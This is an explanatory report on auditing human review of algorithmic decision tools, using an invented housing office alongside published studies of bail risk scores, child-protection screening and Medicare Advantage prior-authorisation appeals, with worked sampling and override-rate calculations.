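The second housing reviewer should read the original documents without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The European Union paper calls this a parallel review. In a sequential review, the second person checks the first one's decision. This suits cases where the office wants the reasoning examined, but it gives weaker evidence that the answer is right. A parallel review of all 2,000 recommended refusals would take another 667 hours, so the office might keep it for cases where a mistake could leave someone homeless.

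### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on a tool for years may become less able to decide without it. The office would then have no good way to check the tool or to carry on when it fails. The ICO suggests having a manual process to fall back on, which depends on staff still being able to do the work.

The best-known evidence from experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The drop is worrying, but the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of it. The study also involved only 19 doctors and cannot show whether they had lost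 a skill or were just less attentive when the AI was off, or whether the effect would last.

Students can also do worse after losing access to AI. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had never used it. Since the students who practised with AI were still learning, they may have failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one.

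He and colleagues found the opposite. Novices who had AI help with their first 15 scans correctly diagnosed 87.7% of the next 15 without it, compared with 77.8% for those who had never had help. The scans stayed visible throughout and the best performers earned money, so the novices could compare the AI's answer with the evidence and had a reason to do so. A housing officer may learn in the same way by reading the file alongside the recommendation, but probably not by reading only the summary.

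The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing how people decide without the tool. Each of three housing reviewers could decide 20 random files without it every quarter, while a senior officer separately works out the right answers. The 240 files a year would take the reviewers 80 hours. That sample would be large enough to reliably detect a fall in the team's accuracy from 90% to 80%, but not to 87%. Twenty files are far too few to judge one reviewer in one quarter.

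The office should run the first round before it introduces the tool, so that it has a baseline for later results. Even then, a decline might reflect harder files or new staff. Steady results would be reassuring about what reviewers can do when they know they are working alone, but reviewers may take less care in everyday work with a recommendation on the screen.

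## Outcome checks: were the final decisions right?

Capable reviewers with enough time can still refuse people who qualify, so an office also needs to check its final decisions. There are three possible standards for a right decision, and what the office should check depends on which one applies.

| Standard | A decision is right if | Example | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later event | It leads to a better result than the alternative would have | Deciding not to investigate a report about a child who then stays safe | Follow-up data, ideally from a randomised trial |
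| Correct application of rules | It follows from the rules and the facts | Refusing housing because income is above the limit | Re-review of a random sample |
| Defensible judgement | A competent person could reach it for good reasons | Admitting one strong student instead of another | Several independent decisions on the same file, and a panel that examines the reasons |

One office may need all three. In the invented housing office, the income limit is a rule, the hardship exception calls for judgement, and a refused family becoming homeless would be a later event.

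A single bad event doesn't prove that a decision was wrong, so only rates over many cases are informative. If a bank lends to 100 people who each have a 2% risk of default, about two will default, although lending to them was sensible.

Even rates are hard to interpret for judgements. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in the courts, contrasts missed court dates, which give a fairly clear benchmark, with the legal correctness of an opinion, which is very hard to measure. If five housing officers read the same hardship file and split three to two, the two in the minority are not necessarily mistaken. But the split shows that the result depends on which officer handles the file, and the office may want a clearer rule.

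An office can also test whether an irrelevant factor affects its judgements, as Lee and colleagues did in the college admissions experiment. Passing doesn't show that the judgements are right, since an officer who decided by tossing a coin would also pass.

### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

A selectively observed outcome is a result that can be seen only for people who received a particular decision. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, grants 800 and refuses 200. Of the 800 borrowers, 70 default. The bank does not know how many of the 200 refused applicants would have repaid, because they received no loan. The number could be anything from 0 to 200, so between 70 and 270 of the bank's decisions turned out badly.

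The loan officer may have refused applicants because of something not in the data, such as evasive answers in an interview. The bank could therefore be wrong to guess that they would have behaved like borrowers with similar incomes.

This gap makes it misleading to compare officers on visible outcomes. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 have a 5% risk of default, 300 have a 15% risk and 200 have a 40% risk. Both officers can tell the groups apart. The cautious officer lends only to the safest group, and the generous one also lends to the middle group.

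| | Cautious officer | Generous officer |
|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 500 | 800 |
| Defaults | 25 | 70 |
| Default rate | 5% | 9% |

The cautious officer's lower default rate makes her look better, but she is no better at judging risk. If the bank makes money on any loan with a risk below 20%, she has turned away 300 good customers, and her default rate does not count them. A manager who rewards low default rates will teach officers to refuse people.

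Real officers may also receive different kinds of applicants, perhaps because one works in a richer district. Assigning applicants to officers at random removes this problem, since the two groups will then be alike except for chance. The bank can also learn something about the extra loans. The generous officer made 300 more loans and had 45 more defaults, so the extra loans had a default rate of

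(70 − 25) ÷ (800 − 500) = 15%,

which makes them worth granting. This calculation assumes that she would also lend to everyone the cautious officer accepts. If the two choose different people, the 15% mixes up generosity and skill. Random assignment also reveals nothing about the 200 applicants whom both officers refuse. The bank could lend to a few of them as an experiment, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants to see what happens.

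The housing office largely avoids the problem because another officer can usually determine from the rules and the evidence whether someone qualified, whichever way the first officer decided.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

The housing office's reviewers accepted 1,800 of the 2,000 recommended refusals. To estimate how many were wrong, the office has a computer pick 200 of the 1,800 at random and gives them to officers who took no part in the original decisions. Team leaders should not choose the files, because they might avoid the messy ones.

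The re-reviewer sees the application, the evidence on file on the day of the decision, and the rules then in force. Because this is a parallel review, the office hides the tool's recommendation, explanation and summary, the first officer's decision and reasons, and any later complaint. It also mixes in some approvals so that the re-reviewer cannot guess the original decision.

When she disagrees with the first officer, either of them could be right. If she misjudged 3% of the correct refusals in the sample, she would wrongly count about six of them as errors. A senior officer therefore settles each disagreement by reading both sets of reasons without knowing which decision took effect. The senior officer then records the rule and document used to settle it. If the rules allow either answer, the office should count the case as a difference of judgement, not an error.

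Two officers can make the same mistake, so the senior officer should also check perhaps 20 files on which they agreed. Officers cannot find a mistake caused by a missing document by reviewing the file again, so the office might call another 20 refused applicants to check the main facts.

Suppose that 13 of the 200 refusals prove wrong. That is 6.5%, which suggests about 117 wrong refusals among the 1,800. Another random sample would probably give a slightly different number, so the office also needs a range. For small percentages, Wilson's formula for a 95% interval works well:

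(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.065, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the result is 3.8% to 10.8%, or roughly 70 to 195 wrong refusals a year. The office can be confident that it has a real problem, but it can be sure the problem has shrunk since last year only if the change is large.

A bigger sample narrows the range slowly. With 800 files and the same error rate, the interval would be 5.0% to 8.4%, or about 90 to 152 wrong refusals. At 20 minutes a file, the first reading would take 267 hours instead of 67. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate, which is reasonable for this office. But precision depends mainly on the number of files sampled, so an office with 150 refusals a year would learn very little from a 10% sample of 15 files.

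Re-reviewing only the overrides would reveal people whom reviewers wrongly approved, but it would miss every wrong refusal they failed to correct, because those are all among the accepted recommendations. Offices may still be tempted to limit the check this way because overrides are fewer and look more suspicious. Whether the 200 overrides were accurate is a separate question.

The EDPS checklist also calls for samples to include both positive and negative outcomes. If the office re-reviewed 200 of its 8,000 approvals and found four wrong, the 2% error rate would imply about 160 wrong approvals a year, with a range of about 60 to 400. The estimate of 160 is higher than the estimated number of wrong refusals. A wrong approval probably does less harm to the applicant than a wrong refusal, but it may deny a home to someone who qualifies.

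### Testing a pretrial risk score

Re-review works poorly for bail, because a second judge cannot tell from the file whether a defendant would have committed a crime if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* how a randomised trial can partly solve this problem. They count two kinds of mistake. A judge can release someone without cash bail who then commits a crime, or demand cash bail from someone who would not have committed a crime without it. The second kind cannot be observed directly, because no one can see what the defendant would have done without cash bail.

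Now suppose that a court shows judges a risk score in a randomly chosen half of cases. Both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If judges with the score release 25 more of these people, they must also be demanding unnecessary bail from 25 fewer. In an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each half, the results might be:

| Decision and result | Without the score | With the score |
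|---|---|---|
| Released, then rearrested | 180 | 175 |
| Released, not rearrested | 520 | 545 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

The change in the number of mistakes is (175 − 180) − (545 − 520) = −30. Leaving chance aside, the score prevented about 30 mistakes, though the court still doesn't know how many mistakes judges make in total. The method requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision.

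A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). This tool uses criminal history and age to score the risks that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and an accompanying formula recommends whether to require cash bail. Court staff gave the judge the printout if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases and found little overall effect on decisions. Judges released 74.4% of defendants without cash bail when the printout was provided and 74.8% when it was withheld. Using the same early data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of judges' decisions.

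The final results suggest that the near-zero average hid changes in opposite directions. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants who scored five out of six for the risk of new crime, 45% got release without cash bail when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. However, 28% of defendants in the group with scores and 27% in the other group committed new crimes, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly either.

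Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in this county, or bail itself may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a more lenient decision but not under a stricter one. For the other 95%, even a perfect score could not have changed the outcome by changing the bail decision.

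The same score had a clearer effect on decisions in a Utah trial of 9,855 cases, analysed in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Judges released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and 24% when they had one. Whether this was an improvement depends partly on values. The more harmful one considers cash bail itself, compared with a new crime, the more often giving judges the score comes out better in the analysis. Rearrest rates alone cannot show whether decisions improved. They were higher after cash bail than after release, which may be because judges had recognised the riskier defendants, but bail may also have put some people under financial strain that led them to commit crimes.

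### The child protection trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a trial of a risk-scoring tool in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They have only minutes for each family and investigate about 30% of reports. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. It did not use the new allegation, which the team read for itself.

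For 17 months from November 2020, the researchers randomly assigned households to have a score available or not. The trial covered 4,681 children, and families reported again stayed in their original group. Teams could ignore the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers measured harm mainly through statewide hospital records. This was a good choice because further reports and removals depend partly on what neighbours, teachers and the agency itself decide to do. Hospital records also exist for children the agency never visited, which reduces the problem of selectively observed outcomes, but they miss untreated injuries.

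Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, a fall of about 0.03 admissions per child from an average of 0.17. The evidence for this result is moderate (p = 0.068), and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. All six moved in the right direction, and the result held up under several other ways of building the index.

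The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. The overall investigation rate stayed the same, and the teams were no more likely than before to investigate children with high scores, so they were not simply following the score. Their notes suggest that the score saved them effort in piecing together the family's history, which let them pay more attention to what had recently changed.

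For 11% of children in the group with scores, the team tried to open the tool but found it temporarily unavailable. These children's results were similar to those of the group without scores, as one would expect if seeing the score made the difference. The trial found no significant effect on further reports or removals to foster care, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

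Grimon and Mills note that the pretrial study covered only one judge, while theirs covered about 170 workers. But one county's results may not carry over to a place with different staff or a different tool. *Man and Machine* concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### When to run a trial and when to sample

A trial can show what difference a tool made. The Colorado trial showed that children were safer because their teams had seen a score, which rereading files could not have shown. But the trial could not identify which of the uninvestigated children the teams should have visited. Re-review does identify individual mistakes, so the housing office could write to the 13 people it wrongly refused.

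The housing office could run a trial by withholding the tool for half its applicants and re-reviewing decisions in both groups. It should compare wrong decisions as a share of all applicants, not of refusals, because officers with and without the tool may refuse different people. To reliably detect a fall in wrong decisions from 3% to 2%, the office would need to re-review about 3,800 applications in each group. This would take more than 2,500 hours, compared with 67 hours for a sample of 200 refusals. Trials are more practical where someone else already records the outcome for everyone, as hospitals did in Colorado, and where the organisation can still withhold the tool, which is easiest before its use becomes routine.

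Trials are also slow. Dane County stopped randomising at the end of 2019 and received its final report in January 2024, by which time a supplier might have replaced the tool. Trials can also underestimate a tool's benefit if reviewers apply what they learn from it to cases where they don't have it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how a trial's method of assigning cases to judges could change the measured effect.

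If a trial is impossible, an organisation can sometimes compare cases from just before and just after it introduces a tool. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) makes this comparison for a Texas county that adopted risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect did not last beyond two months. An eight-week evaluation would have missed that the effect ended, so an organisation should keep taking samples even after a good early result.

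## Override checks: did the reviewer improve on the tool?

An office's final decisions can be good because its tool is accurate, even if its reviewers make them slightly worse. To learn what the reviewers add, the office has to compare their decisions with the ones they would have made by always following the tool. The two sets differ only in the cases where reviewers overrode the tool.

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that reviewers considered. In the invented housing office, it is 200 ÷ 2,000, or 10%. Dividing the same 200 overrides by all 10,000 applications would give 2%, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a published rate.

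The override rate measures how often reviewers disagreed with the tool, whether or not they were right. In a year when 15% of the recommended refusals are wrong and reviewers override 200 of them, the rate is the same whether 180 of those overrides are right or only 30. The office could expect 30 if reviewers picked the 200 files at random.

| Recommended refusals | 180 right overrides: accepted | 180 right overrides: overridden | 30 right overrides: accepted | 30 right overrides: overridden |
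|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right (1,700) | 1,680 | 20 | 1,530 | 170 |
| Recommendation wrong (300) | 120 | 180 | 270 | 30 |
| Total (2,000) | 1,800 | 200 | 1,800 | 200 |

The override rate is 10% in both versions, and without review there would have been 300 errors. In the first version, 120 people who qualify are still refused and 20 who do not qualify are approved, so 140 errors remain. In the second, those counts are 270 and 170, so 440 errors remain, and the office would have done better to follow the tool and save 667 hours of reading.

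If r is the number of right overrides, the errors that remain are

(300 − r) + (200 − r) = 500 − 2r.

Reviewers therefore break even when r is 100, or half of their overrides, if the two kinds of error are equally bad. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong approval, they break even at 50 right overrides, but 30 is still too few.

The office can estimate r by re-reviewing a random sample of overrides. A sample of 50 would take about 17 hours. Roughly 45 of those overrides would prove right in the first version, and seven or eight in the second.

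Without such a check, a high or low override rate can be interpreted in almost any way. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could reflect an accurate tool and attentive officers, or a poor tool and officers who had stopped thinking. The rate also depends on the negative consequences of an override for the person making it, as Albright found with Kentucky's bail judges.

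### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) measured the accuracy of overrides by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores for missing a court date and for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of these two kinds of misconduct, so all their decisions could be assessed against the same standard.

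A strict judge, like the cautious loan officer in the earlier example, can have better visible results without being better at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, they compared her results with those of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does will get the same results as it does, however strict or lenient she is, so she can do better or worse only by ranking them differently.

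Misconduct is also observed only for defendants who are released. The researchers dealt with this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within a given shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their results show how that whole group of defendants tends to behave. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers drew a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Without the rota, using only best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained people, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

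With it, the estimate was 90%. At the judges' own release rates, misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, though that figure is much less certain. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest. That figure would have been an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, so the people they detained were, if anything, less risky than those they released.

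91% of judges still did worse when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, to allow for the possibility that judges cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates. Extending the line to 100% is a more serious assumption. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges did worse.

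The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The estimates were too noisy to identify these judges exactly, so the researchers compared those who had very probably done worse than the algorithm with all the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they overrode the algorithm, and they used its inputs in much the same way. They also did not clearly differ in years of experience, political affiliation or whether they had a law degree, but former police officers were more likely to be in the weaker group.

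The weaker and stronger judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

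The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard a case about someone else's arrest for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

### Call workers who saw a faulty score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), reports better results for reviewers. Staff on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the risk of removal from home was high enough, the screen also marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

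The county later discovered that database queries had returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores for some families. Showing workers wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical, but after this accident the researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did.

Workers investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake, which means they overrode 34% and 43% respectively. They did even better when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations into these underestimated calls led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the others in the same band. This suggests that the workers chose well, although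 the agency decides who gets services. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

The two studies are compatible, partly because they tested reviewers differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers could tell a faulty score from the one a working tool would have shown. The bail study compared judges with a working tool and used later events to see which was right. A reviewer may be able to correct faulty scores and still be less accurate than a working tool.

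The workers also had more information than the bail judges. They had heard the call and could look up the correct records, and many had learned to decide from those records before the tool existed. The judges generally decided from the report alone, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes and in which they rarely asked the defendant anything. A worker could also find a mistake by checking the file, such as a zero in a field where the file shows three earlier investigations, but a judge had no way to check in advance whether a defendant would come to court.

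On this evidence, housing officers should be good at overriding the tool when it has used the wrong income and the payslip is in the file, but they may be much worse when they rely on an impression of the applicant. The office can test this by sorting its re-reviewed overrides by the ground the officer recorded. The 180 right overrides, for instance, might include 88 of the 90 based on out-of-date income, 67 of the 70 based on a relevant fact the tool lacked, and only 25 of the 40 based on the hardship exception. The office would then know that it needs a clearer hardship rule, even though the total of 180 looks reassuring.

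### Test cases

Re-reviewing overrides shows how reviewers dealt with the errors they happened to meet, while test cases let the office choose which errors to check. For example, an officer might receive an invented application in which the tool recommends refusal because of last year's income, although the latest payslip shows that the applicant qualifies. Because the office knows the right answer, it can see whether the officer finds it.

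The ICO's audit toolkit calls this kind of test "mystery shopping" and lists it as an option to consider rather than a measure the regulator expects. Its one-sentence description doesn't make clear exactly what the reviewer should see. A consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), is more specific. Under it, an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks that the reviewer disagrees with them. The EDPS checklist recommends recording the accuracy and speed of each response. It allows such tests only when they neither affect individuals nor impair the reviewers' performance.

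The AP wants these checks to recur and the EDPS wants them to happen regularly, but neither specifies how often. The ICO does not mention frequency.

The EDPS recommends Threat Image Projection, a technique from airport security, as a way to keep people attentive and help them learn. Screeners who watch X-ray images of luggage almost never see a real threat, and people become less vigilant when what they are looking for is rare. Software therefore adds realistic but fictional threats to the images at unpredictable moments. The screener has to respond, then learns immediately whether she found the threat or missed it. The EDPS gives no figures for how much this improves detection.

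An office can easily copy the unpredictable timing and immediate feedback, but realism is harder. Software can add a knife to the image of any suitcase, whereas a believable housing file needs payslips, a bank statement and a landlord's letter that agree with one another. An officer who phones the landlord will also discover that the file is fake.

Real errors are also more common in the housing office than at the airport. If three officers share the 2,000 recommended refusals, each sees about 100 wrong recommendations a year and needs few test cases to stay alert. Test cases would be more useful among the 1,000 refusals with a confidence score of 99%, where each officer would see only three or four real errors a year.

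The office might start with 60 test cases a year, 20 for each officer, which would take about 20 hours. If the officers caught 42 of the 60, their detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. That is precise enough for the office to judge whether the team has a problem. For one officer who caught 14 of 20, the interval would run from 48% to 85%, which is too wide to rank her against her colleagues. The office should also plant some fictional files with correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer who suspected a test could pass it by overriding the tool.

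Some precautions would keep the tests from harming applicants:

- The office never alters the recommendation on a real application. If the officer missed the change, someone who qualifies could lose a home.
- The software stops a fictional case before it generates a letter or takes a place on the waiting list, and leaves it out of the statistics and of any data the supplier uses to retrain the tool.
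- Managers allow extra hours for the tests, so that real applicants do not wait longer.
- Officers know that tests take place, and learn that a case was a test as soon as they have decided it. They also know that they must treat every file as real until then, since an unusual applicant might otherwise look like a trick.

The office can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so even a perfect result doesn't show that officers would catch other kinds. Officers who catch every missed job loss might still overlook an undiscovered fault, which only re-review of real cases could reveal.

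### Comparing reviewers

If the office assigns files at random, each of its three reviewers should receive about 667 recommended refusals, about 100 of them wrong. The 200 overrides, 180 of them right, might then divide among the reviewers as follows.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Right overrides | Share right | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 100% | 80 |
| B | 67 | 65 | 97% | 37 |
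| C | 113 | 95 | 84% | 23 |

Reviewer A makes no wrong overrides, but she misses 80 wrong refusals. Reviewer C makes 18 wrong overrides and still leaves the fewest errors. A manager who ranked the three reviewers only by the accuracy of their overrides would put the one who leaves the most errors first and the one who leaves the fewest last.

But a high override rate is not generally a sign of skill. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in which hiring managers who overrode more often made worse hires. Reviewer C does well because most of her overrides are right.

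A real office could not see the last column and would have to estimate it from samples. If it re-reviewed 67 acceptances by each person, it would find about eight errors for A, four for B, and one or none for C. Chance could easily account for the difference between eight and four. The bail study had about 610 cases per judge, but Angelova and colleagues still considered most of their estimates too imprecise to judge individuals. However, a judge's results in the first half of the period helped predict her results in the second half, so the differences in skill were real. One year's figures can justify a closer look at someone's files, but they are hardly enough to judge her skill, especially if the office does not assign files at random.

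An easier comparison is to give all three reviewers the same 20 files and see where they differ. The EDPS checklist recommends documenting how often reviewers agree.

### Warning signs and targets

Some patterns in the log, such as a reviewer who never overrides the tool, are worth investigating before anyone has re-reviewed a case. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) notes that UK and EU regulators have long advised reviewers not to "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. But a lack of overrides is weak evidence when the reviewer has handled few files. If the usual override rate is 10%, a reviewer no different from her colleagues has about a one in eight chance of making no overrides in 20 files. In 50 files, the chance is about one in 200, and a manager should read some of those files.

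Very short review times are another sign, but only when compared with those for similar files. An overall average could hide an officer's one-minute review of 30 pages of medical letters.

Sudden shifts in the override rate are harder to interpret. The housing office sees about 167 recommended refusals a month, so it should expect about 17 overrides, and chance alone would put most months between 9 and 24. A month with only four overrides might follow an improvement to the tool, a change in who applied, or a manager's complaint about overrides at the weekly meeting. One shocking case can also move the rate, as the weaker bail judges show. Comparing the date of the shift with the dates of software updates, staff changes and new instructions would narrow down the causes.

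The AP treats the number of overrides as a starting point for further investigation. It also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm, depending on how the organisation conducts and explains the monitoring.

A target for overrides would do more harm. Under a 10% target, an officer who had overridden only 5% of her files by November could catch up by overriding whatever came next. If she chose without regard to the evidence, about 85% of those overrides would be wrong. A colleague who had already reached 10% would have a reason not to override wrong refusals.

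The right override rate also changes with the tool. If version 3.3 cut the number of wrong refusals from 300 to 150, perfect reviewers would override 7.5% of the recommendations. To reach 10%, they would have to give homes to 50 people who do not qualify. The EDPS checklist also suggests the error detection rate, which is a better measure of how well reviewers do their job. But an officer could score 100% by overriding every recommendation, so the office would also have to count her wrong overrides.

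## Complaints and appeals as evidence of error

Re-reviews and test cases depend on what the office has on file. A refused applicant may know that the file is wrong, so complaints and appeals can reveal errors that no officer could find by reading the file.

A complaint is any expression of dissatisfaction, including with a delay or a rude phone call, and it need not include a request for a different result. An appeal is a request to change the decision, made to someone with the power to do so. People request human intervention when they want a person to review a fully automated decision. One letter can contain all three. If an applicant to the invented housing office writes that a computer refused her, that the office has her income wrong and that nobody answers the phone, the office should not file her letter only as a complaint about the phone line.

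### What the law lets people ask for

In the UK, Article 22C, *Safeguards for automated decision-making*, entitles people to information about a decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says representations can include facts the organisation missed. Whoever intervenes must be able to change the decision, and should consider both the original data and any new evidence. The organisation has one month to act, or up to three if the request is complex or is one of several from the same person.

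Similarly, when a solely automated decision is based on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR, reproduced in EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, guarantees people at least human intervention, a chance to express their view and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision instead, people must still have suitable safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that these may include human intervention.

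If the housing office's reviewers take a meaningful part in every refusal, the people they refuse have none of these rights and must rely on whatever appeal housing law or the office's procedure offers. The office could avoid this odd result by offering everyone the same review.

EU law already goes further for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024) lets them ask for an explanation and a review of decisions "taken or supported by" algorithmic systems, according to a summary by the equality network Equinet (2024). The right therefore still applies when a human reviewer is involved. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

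People also need to know that an organisation used a tool, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that they often do not. An applicant who is unaware of the housing tool can still appeal against her refusal, but she cannot suggest that the tool misread her payslip, and the office may treat her appeal as an ordinary dispute about income. Asylum claimants are in this position because the Home Office does not tell them about its AI summaries. A job applicant may not even learn that there was a decision if a tool ranks the application too low for anyone to read. An absence of complaints about an undisclosed tool is therefore no evidence that it works. The refusal letter should name the tool and explain what it contributed.

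### What the success rate of appeals can show

Suppose that the housing office refuses 1,800 people, 120 of them wrongly. Ninety appeal and 45 win. If the appeal officers are always right, the figures are as follows.

| | Appealed | Did not appeal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| Rightly refused | 45 | 1,635 | 1,680 |
| Total | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |

Half of the appeals succeeded, but only 6.7% of the refusals were wrong. The rates differ because 37.5% of the people who were wrongly refused appealed, compared with 2.7% of those who were correctly refused. Applying the 50% success rate to all 1,800 refusals would give 900 wrong refusals, far too many. Counting only successful appeals would give 45 and miss the 75 people who qualified but never appealed.

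A real office would know only the bottom row and the number of wins. From these it could conclude that between 45 and 1,755 refusals were wrong, or 2.5% to 97.5% of them. It would need to re-review a random sample of refusals to narrow the range.

Appeals also reveal almost nothing about wrong approvals, because the people who benefit have no reason to object. A family further down the waiting list may lose a home to a family that was wrongly approved, but it receives no letter about that family's application.

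Appeals are much better at showing that a particular kind of error exists than at showing how often it occurs. One applicant with a payslip can prove that the tool misreads payslips of that type, even if nobody else complains.

### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people. More than half of those eligible now get their cover from private insurers, through plans called Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must agree to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it.

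According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered, which is about 380,000, or 9% of all denials. Nobody appealed against 3.6 million of the denials, and the figures do not show how many of those were wrong.

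KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the latest figures. In 2025, insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. That denial rate is about 50% higher than the 2024 rate, but the two are not directly comparable. The new figures cover only the largest insurers and exclude urgent requests, and KFF weighted them by number of members instead of number of requests. The weighting probably raises the average, because UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer, has a high denial rate but received few requests per member in 2024. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so the latest figure in this series for the share of denials appealed is from 2024.

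A reversal does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake. As KFF points out, the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. Medicare Advantage insurers also have a reason to reverse their denials, because any denial they uphold on appeal automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to concede them. In two other insurance markets without automatic independent review, insurers reversed only 47% and 43% of appealed denials in 2025, so the success rate partly reflects how the appeal system works.

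Differences between types of care are just as easy to misread. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for care after a hospital stay. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Reversals as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 2% |
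| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 7% |
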